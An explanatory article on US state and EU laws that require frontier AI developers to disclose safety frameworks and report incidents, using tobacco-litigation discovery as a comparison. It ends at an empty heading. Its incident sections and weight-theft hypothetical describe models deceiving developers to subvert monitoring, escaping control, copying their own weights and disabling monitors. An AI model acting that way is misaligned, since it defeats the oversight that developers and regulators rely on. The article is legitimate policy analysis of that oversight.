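# Safety disclosure and incident reporting laws for frontier AI developers

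## What lawsuits exposed about tobacco, and what a substitute must do

Safety disclosure and incident reporting laws for frontier AI developers require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents to government. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act all impose such duties. These duties exist because a developer knows much more about its models' dangers than outsiders do, and the public might otherwise learn of those dangers only from a disaster.

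For decades, cigarette makers publicly denied that their product was dangerous while holding evidence that it was. Lawsuits, not reporting duties, eventually brought most of that evidence out. If disclosure laws are to bring out evidence of AI's dangers sooner than the courts did for tobacco, it helps to know how the courts did it and what they needed.

### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of an American civil lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over internal documents and testify under oath. The plaintiff lists the documents it wants, and the defendant must search its files and either produce them or explain its objection. If the objection looks weak, the plaintiff can ask the judge to order the defendant to comply, and a defendant who disobeys risks fines or worse. Witnesses testify in depositions, where the opposing lawyer questions them outside the courtroom.

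The main lawful ground for refusing to hand over papers is privilege. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and the related work-product rule covers material that lawyers prepare for litigation. A company that withholds such papers normally has to list them in a log, with author, date, recipients and subject, so the other side at least learns that they exist. Neither protection applies when a client uses a lawyer to further a fraud. Under the crime-fraud exception, a judge who sees enough initial evidence of this can order the company to hand the papers over.

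### Forty years of lost suits

Smokers began suing in the 1950s, after the first studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer, and for about forty years they lost. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton give the most detailed account of why in *Decades of Deceit* (1999). All three represented Minnesota against the industry, so their descriptions of it should be read with some caution, but they cite the company papers by file number and the rulings by date.

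In the early cases, the companies disputed that smoking caused cancer. A jury sided with R.J. Reynolds in a 1960 trial, and the appeals court added that a manufacturer is not "an insurer against the unknowable". But in 1953 Claude Teague, a Reynolds scientist, had surveyed the cancer literature for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues are sure that papers like this one would have changed the verdict. That is an advocate's guess, and Teague was summarizing other people's research, but his survey would have made it harder to call the risk "unknowable".

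When smokers sued again in the 1980s, the industry argued that everybody knew the risks and smokers had chosen to run them. One of these cases, *Cipollone v. Liggett*, produced the first court order that released thousands of pages of confidential documents. The case did not make later lawsuits easier, partly because suing the companies was so expensive. A lawyer for Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memorandum that the company won by making the opposing lawyer spend everything he had. The companies also obtained confidentiality orders covering the documents they produced, so each new plaintiff had to start from nothing. After ten years of tobacco litigation, the law firm behind *Cipollone* asked to withdraw in 1993.

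In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, leaked about 4,000 pages of the company's internal papers. A set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who put it in the university library. *The move to open* recounts that the tobacco companies sued and the university won. Counts of the leaked material differ. *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (Glantz, 2025) puts the library's original collection at 1,381 documents and about 9,000 pages.

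### Minnesota, 1994 to 1998

In August 1994 the State of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. The change of plaintiff mattered because the industry could argue that an individual smoker had chosen to smoke, but could not argue this about a state.

The companies first offered Minnesota only the documents they had already produced in other cases, and many observers thought these, plus the leak, were all anyone needed. Minnesota's lawyers refused the offer. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages in all earlier litigation, eventually produced more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. Together, the defendants produced roughly 35 million pages.

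Minnesota's lawsuit went through almost four years of motions. Defense lawyers claimed not to know what the state meant by "addictive" or "smoking and health". The two sides fought for sixteen months over indexes that the companies' lawyers had made of their files. The judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, calculated that five attorneys, each reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day, would need nine years to read the nine million pages then expected. He ordered the companies to hand over the factual parts of the indexes. Some papers were outside the country. Philip Morris did sensitive research at a laboratory in Cologne, and a handwritten note from the files of the company's research director contained an instruction to ship all documents there. Fitzpatrick called the company's failure to search its affiliates' files "an egregious attempt to hide information".

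The last dispute was over privilege, which the companies claimed for more than 230,000 documents. Reynolds alone claimed it for over 19,000 documents about scientific research into smoking and health. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick found enough initial evidence of crime or fraud to start opening the files. Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* reported that he cautioned he had not concluded that any crime or fraud took place. Reading every document would have taken one lawyer more than six years, so Fitzpatrick chose to settle the claims by subject, using categories that Minnesota's lawyers had proposed. A court-appointed special master reviewed a random sample, heard the companies' arguments, and recommended releasing about 39,000 documents. Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendation in March 1998, and the United States Supreme Court refused to intervene on April 6. *DOC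 RELEASE...State's attorneys get doctors 3 years later* (McCallum, 1998) reports that the companies delivered more than a hundred boxes that afternoon.

They settled a month later, just before the case went to the jury, agreeing to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million. The settlement kept two document depositories open to the public, and a wider agreement with 46 states followed in November. The tobacco archive at the UCSF Industry Documents Library began with 40 million pages that the companies supplied after that wider agreement. By 2011 it held 79 million pages, according to Medical Xpress (2011). The whole library, which now covers several industries, had passed 136 million pages by May 2025, by Glantz's count.

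### What the companies knew

Alan Rodgman, a senior scientist at Reynolds, wrote in 1962 that the evidence that cigarette smoke is a health hazard was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". Two years later, the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 1983 Reynolds ran an advertisement saying that the link between smoking and lung cancer was "an open controversy". In the Minnesota case, the company still denied that science had established that smoking causes any type of cancer.

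Reynolds withheld another of Rodgman's reports, "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies" (1955), for 43 years. In its privilege log, the company described the report as work done at the legal department's request to assist in giving legal advice, although nothing on the title page suggests that a lawyer requested or received it.

In January 1954 the leading manufacturers had also published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and they pledged to fund research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" with a board of disinterested advisers. Twenty years later Alexander Spears, a top scientist at Lorillard, wrote in a memo to the company's president that the industry had chosen its joint research projects for purposes such as public relations, political relations and "position for litigation",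 rather than to meet specific scientific goals.

Minnesota's lawyers picked these papers out of millions, and the companies accused them of cherry-picking. The special master answered that the companies had neither disputed the documents' contents nor offered others from their own files to show that the selection was unfair. In 2006 a federal judge in a separate case also found that the companies had conspired to mislead the public about the dangers of smoking, according to MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006). The evidence that the companies' private knowledge and public statements diverged for decades is about as good as historical evidence gets.

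Still, discovery reaches only what somebody wrote down and kept. Reynolds opened a laboratory for animal experiments in 1967, saw signs of emphysema in mice, and in 1970 abruptly closed it and fired 26 scientists. A memo in British American Tobacco's files tied the closure to a "tacit agreement" among American companies not to do such research in-house. In 1979 a Brown & Williamson lawyer wrote about handling scientific reports in ways that would give some protection against discovery, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Once-Secret Files May Torch Tobacco Defense*. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study built on the archive, treats its findings as conservative because the companies had a history of destroying documents. The 39,000 documents were only about one in six of those the companies had claimed were privileged.

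### Five tests for a substitute

The tobacco record suggests five questions to put to any law that is supposed to do discovery's work.

1. Does it apply early enough? Rodgman's 1955 report came out in 1998. By then it could help to apportion blame and money, but it was far too late to warn anybody.
2. Can anyone check what the company says? The Frank Statement was a safety disclosure of a sort, and a newspaper reader in 1954 had no means of testing it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, draw the same lesson from tobacco. They argue that transparency alone is insufficient, since companies can distort public understanding in spite of the available evidence, and that someone independent has to verify the claims.
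3. Does withholding cost the company anything? Fitzpatrick fined Brown & Williamson $100,000 and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota Draws a Line In Snow on Big Tobacco*, threatened $100,000 for each further day. Against a settlement of more than $6 billion, the fine was trivial. The penalties that probably hurt were of another kind: he struck out privilege claims, and he told the jury that it could assume the missing research was unfavorable to the company.
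4. Does the public see the result? Under the old confidentiality orders, what one plaintiff's lawyer learned was useless to the next. Once the depositories opened, any researcher, journalist or rival litigant could read the same files.
5. Does an opponent choose the questions, and can that opponent reach papers written for internal eyes? Left to choose, the companies offered Minnesota what they had already given to others. Rodgman and Spears were candid because they were writing to colleagues.

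By 1998 discovery did well on every test except timing, where it did very badly. A reporting law is likely to do well on timing and worse on the other tests. The fifth test looks the hardest for a statute to meet, because a report written to satisfy a law is, almost by definition, not written for internal use.

### Why this route is slow to open for AI

A lawsuit like those against tobacco companies needs a plaintiff who has already been harmed and evidence that the product caused the harm. Tobacco plaintiffs had both early on. Hospitals were full of patients, and epidemiologists could compare smokers with non-smokers. A 1954 American Cancer Society study, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Even with this evidence, the decisive documents took another 44 years to emerge.

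Catastrophic risk from AI, roughly an event with dozens of casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage, has no such record. Smoking kills many people over decades, so researchers can measure its effects statistically. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, with no earlier cases to count and no control group. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report California's governor requested, borrow the phrase "evidence dilemma" for this problem. Governments that act on thin evidence may impose useless measures, while governments that wait may be too late to prevent harm. In mid-2025, they found clear evidence of harms such as scams, bias and privacy violations, and unclear but growing evidence on others, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Break-ins by developers' own agents in 2026 added to the evidence on hacking, but none was on the scale of a catastrophe.

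People with ordinary injuries can already sue AI companies, and California has sued OpenAI. Discovery in such a case might turn up documents about catastrophic risk. But the plaintiff's lawyers would have to tie their requests to the harm in the complaint, and in a suit over a scam or a leaked medical file, they would have little reason to ask about bioweapons testing.

The comparison with tobacco requires only that the company holds the evidence and outsiders cannot yet force its disclosure, not that AI developers are as dishonest as the cigarette makers were. Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to suggest that the motives match, and they note that many developers have published safety frameworks voluntarily.

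The disclosure laws try to act earlier than lawsuits by requiring developers to publish their safety practices and report specified incidents whether or not anyone has sued. They cover developers based on the models they build and, for the heavier state duties, their revenue. On paper, the laws largely meet the test of timing. But companies still write their own disclosures, which puts them in the same position as the cigarette makers who issued the Frank Statement in 1954, unless the statutes add something that statement lacked.

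## What California, New York and Illinois require

California, New York and Illinois now require large AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and tell state officials about certain incidents. The developers also must not mislead people about the risks. By contrast, the cigarette makers who signed the Frank Statement in 1954 chose what to promise, and no official was responsible for checking whether they kept their promises.

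California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois then copied most of it, often word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul approved an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition, according to the law firm Davis Polk, that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the earlier text. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae (2026).

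According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and became the first state to require independent audits. The New York and Illinois laws start on January 1, 2027, so California's is the only one of the three with any record so far. The three texts are similar enough that a description of California's covers most of the other two.

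### Who has to comply

All three acts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold after its original training run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much computing, so the duties can begin before the model is finished.

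A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue is a rough guide to how much a company can do. A startup with billions from investors but no product on the market would not count as large in any of the three states, however capable its model.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it must also not retaliate against whistleblowers. The other duties apply only to large developers, which must publish a framework, summarize their risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

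The penalties also apply only to large developers. A small frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law in all three states, but none of the acts sets a fine for it. The legislatures presumably wanted to spare smaller companies, and few companies with little revenue can afford training runs of this size. Still, the gap affects incident reporting, which needs a penalty more than the other duties do.

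Most of the duties refer to catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on the model must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
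- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Ten thousand separate AI-assisted frauds that together cost $2 billion would also fall outside the definition, because no single incident comes near the threshold.

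### The framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards in response to those tests;
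- reviewing the tests and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- securing the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing all of this internally;
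- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The acts set no minimum standard for any of these topics. Each developer picks its own thresholds and safeguards, and it could probably cover the topic of outside assessors by saying that it uses them occasionally. New York's wording is slightly stricter, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

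The framework is binding because the developer has a legal duty to comply with it. Had a similar rule applied to the tobacco industry's 1954 pledge of disinterested research, choosing projects for their value in litigation would have been a punishable breach, if anyone had discovered it. An AI developer can still drop a commitment openly. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As the rule is worded, a company could weaken a safeguard up to 30 days before telling the public.

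The transparency report is a separate document, and the company must publish it no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a small developer the required contents are close to a product label:

- the company's website;
- a way to contact the company;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the types of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
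- any general restrictions on use.

None of these items covers the harm the model could do if misused. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. Illinois also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format. A developer can meet the whole requirement in a system card, the long technical document that several companies were already publishing with each new model.

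"Deploy" here means making the model available to third parties for their own use. It does not include giving an outside evaluator access or using the model within the company, so a developer that only uses a model internally never has to publish a transparency report about it.

Companies may redact anything they publish under these acts to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. California's act has no procedure for an official to request the unredacted copy or dispute a redaction. In Illinois, the auditors will see the unredacted copy.

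The five-year rule covers only what a developer cut from its published documents. The acts do not require the developer to keep the underlying test logs, drafts and internal messages, which are the modern counterparts of Rodgman's and Spears's papers.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Whenever a large frontier developer assesses the catastrophic risk of using its own frontier models inside the company, it must send the state a summary of what it found, even if it has not released the model. In California, the summary goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal for these summaries and for incident reports. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

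The default schedule is every three months. In California, a developer may substitute another "reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, while in New York and Illinois the receiving office must agree to the change.

This duty may be the most useful one for catching problems early, since companies often run their most capable models internally before anyone outside can use them. Its weakness is that a company must summarize any assessments it makes, but the clause itself does not require it to make one. A large developer must also describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and then do what it described. A company that promised regular assessments would therefore have to carry them out and summarize them, while one with a vaguer framework would have to do less. Either way, the state receives the company's summary but not the full assessment.

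### What counts as a critical safety incident

Frameworks and transparency reports describe plans and test results. An incident report describes something that went wrong, so it is the document most likely to contain what a company would rather keep to itself. The definition of a critical safety incident is the same in all three states and covers four kinds of event:

1. Compromised weights: somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.)
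2. Catastrophic harm: harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

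An incident involving compromised weights or loss of control qualifies only if someone is physically injured, though one injury of any severity is enough. An escaped model that emptied bank accounts or shut down a company's servers would not qualify under either heading if nobody was injured. The acts also don't define "loss of control", so developers have to decide whether an agent that strayed from its instructions for a few hours was out of control or merely malfunctioning.

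The catastrophic harm category can be read in two ways. On the more natural reading, a catastrophic risk has materialized only when the catastrophe has happened, with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A report would then add little to existing news coverage. On a looser reading, the category covers any harm from an event that could have been catastrophic, such as an autonomous cyberattack that could have caused $1 billion in damage but caused $1 million. A company's lawyers will probably prefer the first reading, and the statutes contain no clear text that an official could cite against it.

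Deception is the only category that can trigger a report before anyone is hurt, and it has the most conditions, all of which must hold. The model itself must do the deceiving, so an employee hiding a problem does not count. It must deceive its developer, which seems to exclude deception aimed only at a user or another company. The deception must serve to get around controls or monitoring. It must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, although deception during ordinary work or a test of something else can still qualify. It must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The acts do not specify a baseline for the increase or how large it must be to count as material, so this condition leaves the company the most room for judgment.

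The timing advantage of incident reports over lawsuits is therefore smaller than it first appears. Except in cases of deception, a company must report an incident only after physical injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk has occurred. Early warnings have to come mostly from the frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, where the company decides what to look for.

### What a report must contain, and when

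The reporting form must have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A few sentences would be enough. The company does not have to attach logs, explain the cause, identify anyone affected, or say how it will prevent a recurrence. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but it does not have to.

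Because a report must give reasons, a company reporting deception must state in writing that its model's behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that is unsure whether an event qualifies must either make that admission or not report the event.

California gives a developer 15 days to report from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a company could argue that it had not discovered one until it finished investigating. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also gives 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. This is the clearest test of the three, because a slow internal inquiry does not postpone the deadline. From January 2027, a developer whose models operate in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

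If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, the developer must still file the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's account of the state's guidance. Because the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, it may not cover a danger that has not yet hurt anyone and involves no deception by the model.

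Members of the public can report incidents too. The receiving offices must review what developers send them and may review what the public sends.

All three states let a developer follow a future federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the office that receives the state reports designates the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their federal reports when they submit them to the federal government. Illinois would accept only a federal system that also requires independent audits.

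### False statements and whistleblowers

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. These bans are not limited to documents that the acts require, so a statement in an interview or a blog post could violate them. The defense applies only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement would not qualify.

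According to National Law Review's summary, New York's earlier text prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the act. The final version covers more kinds of statement and is easier to enforce because it doesn't require proof of knowledge, but it no longer mentions omissions. A half-truth can still be misleading, but a company that says nothing about a danger it had no specific duty to report probably does not violate this clause. Such a ban would have applied to the tobacco companies' public denials, but it would not have required them to publish Rodgman's report.

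California and Illinois try to bring out information held inside frontier developers by protecting employees who disclose it. A developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from making a protected disclosure, and may not retaliate against one who does. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. California protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to that list, but neither state includes journalists.

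Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who came across a troubling memo by chance might not. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other staff. A clause like this would not have protected Merrell Williams, who leaked tobacco industry documents, because he worked for an outside law firm and the documents went to a professor.

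A large developer must also run an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. The developer must send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and report disclosures quarterly to its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused.

In California, an employee who suffers retaliation for a disclosure can sue, ask the court for a quick injunction, and recover attorney's fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois copied the prohibition on retaliation but left out these remedies, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's separate Whistleblower Act. New York's final text has no whistleblower section, although the earlier version prohibited retaliation, according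 to National Law Review's summary.

### Enforcement

The main differences between the three laws are in deadlines and enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
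| Imminent danger to life or health | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Office that receives reports | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney General only | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
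| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Prohibited; the employee may sue | No provision | Prohibited; no remedy in the act itself |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. Each act leaves duties under other laws in place, so a large developer that failed to report the same incident to all three states could owe a combined $3 million in penalties for a first offense.

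A $1 million fine is still small for these companies. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just over the revenue line, and far less for the biggest companies. Repeated violations would cost more, but the acts leave unclear whether a report that arrives a month late is one violation or thirty. The disclosure acts have no equivalent of the Minnesota judge's rulings on privileged files and missing research, so a developer would face such rulings only if somebody took it to court. Publicity might hurt more than the fine, because an Attorney General's lawsuit over a hidden incident would draw a lot of attention and make the incident public.

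### New York gets ready

New York has set up a larger administrative system than the other two states. The Department of Financial Services has a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to administer the act. On November 10, 2026, DIGIT opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1. The registration, which the statute calls a disclosure statement, lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners, and three contacts for official inquiries. Companies renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office.

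From January 1, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford. Infobae reports that a spokeswoman gave no details about how the state would act against companies that do not register.

A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) names Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, as its incoming leader. The unit was still hiring about six weeks before the law was due to take effect.

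DIGIT can also write rules, including new reporting requirements if it decides they would serve safety and transparency. The statute's examples include requiring companies to provide follow-up information after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office. Infobae and EconoTimes mention no rules under this power in their November coverage and describe only duties already in the statute.

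Cal OES has much less freedom. SB 53 expressly authorizes it to make regulations for only one purpose, which is to accept federal reporting rules as equivalent. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its mandate does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the legislature can change. A May 2026 copy of the code on the legal site Counsel Stack still showed the incident-reporting section as enacted.

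### A theft that injures nobody

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer with offices in all three states discovers that hackers have copied the weights of its best model. The hackers can now run the model on their own computers, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Most people would call this a serious safety incident. The company's lawyers check whether it fits any of the four categories.

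The compromised weights category does not apply, because the unauthorized access and exfiltration have not resulted in death or bodily injury. It could apply later if, for example, the thieves used the model to attack a hospital and a patient died. The developer would then have to report the incident once it discovered the connection, though it might never discover it.

Whether the theft caused catastrophic harm is a closer question than it looks. The theft may well have raised the risk that someone will build a weapon with the model's help, but that risk has not materialized. The lawyers might also ask whether the weights count as lost property if they were worth over $1 billion, since the acts include intangible property. But the definition requires the model to do something, such as mount a cyberattack or evade control, and here people did everything. The answer might be different if the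 model had copied out its own weights.

The developer no longer controls one copy of its model, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. But this category also requires death or bodily injury.

The incident does not meet the deception criterion because the hackers, not the model, deceived the company. If the model had hidden the hackers' activity from the security team, the company would have to consider whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and would struggle to argue that it did not.

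So the frontier AI acts in the three states do not require the company to file an incident report about the theft, and the 24-hour warning does not apply either. The company may tell the authorities voluntarily, and other laws could require a notice, for instance if customers' personal data was stolen along with the weights.

Some of the company's other duties still apply. If it did not follow the security practices in its framework, it violated the law in California and New York, and from 2028 the same will be true in Illinois. If it keeps telling customers that its weights are safe, it is probably making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But to enforce these duties, an official would first need to learn of the theft, most likely from an employee.

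California's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that leads to "damage to, or loss of, property". This broader wording helps determine which employees are protected but doesn't change what the company must report. A security engineer who handles such thefts could go to the Attorney General if she reasonably believed that the company had violated its framework or that the theft created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even though the company would have no duty to report the theft itself.

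National Law Review's summary of New York's earlier RAISE Act lists theft, unauthorized access and escape of model weights as safety incidents, with no mention of injury. The final text replaced this with California's narrower definition. DIGIT could probably restore a duty to report such thefts in New York through rulemaking, but California would need a new law.

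## What the EU AI Act requires

In Europe, the developer in that example would probably have to report the theft. If it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, it would have five days to do so, even if the theft had hurt nobody. Under the EU's AI Act, companies publish less about safety than under the American state laws, but they must tell a regulator more, and the regulator can also ask them questions.

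The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) is a single law for all EU member states. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A shorter chapter covers the general-purpose models that many of those products run on. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these models through its AI Office. The duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transition period, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

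### Which models carry systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law firm Steptoe writes that a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

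The Act's 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the states' threshold, and the Act has no revenue test. A startup with a powerful model and hardly any sales would avoid the main duties in California but have to meet all the European ones once it released the model in the EU. Designation could matter more as training requires less compute, because a company might then build a dangerous model without reaching either compute threshold. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

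The Act also covers broader risks than the state laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offense, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum level of harm like the states' 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

A developer's obligations before release are less clear. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. Yet the Commission says that providers must notify it when they are developing a model with systemic risk, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. California's law, by contrast, explicitly mentions internal use and requires a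 summary of its risks. Whether OpenAI had to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could depend on the European exclusion.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of that article. It must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
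- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers have to publish only the training summary. It may help a novelist find out whether a company used her books, but it won't show whether the model can help build a weapon. The technical documentation is more useful for that, and providers have to write it even if no one has asked for it.

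Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests for weaknesses and misuse. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

Article 55 requires developers to reduce risk, while the state acts mostly require them to describe what they have decided to do and then do it. A company whose published framework candidly described weak security could comply with California's law and still violate the EU AI Act. The Act leaves it mostly to the Code of Practice and the Commission to determine how much risk reduction is enough under Article 55.

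### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

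If an escaped model emptied bank accounts, the incident would probably count as serious harm to property under the EU AI Act, although the American loss-of-control category does not cover it. The Act's infrastructure category covers only irreversible disruption, so a company could argue that a power cut that ended the next day does not qualify.

A near miss does not meet this definition, because the incident must lead to harm. The state laws have one trigger that does not require harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but the EU definition has no equivalent. If a developer caught its model disabling a monitor and no harm resulted, the developer might have to report this under California law but not under the EU AI Act.

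The wording is also difficult to apply because it refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to providers of models, who may know little about what happens inside another company's product. The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but according to the law firm A&O Shearman, it addresses high-risk AI systems, which have their own reporting duty under Article 73. Model providers can use the guidance's examples but can't be sure those examples apply to them.

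### The Code of Practice

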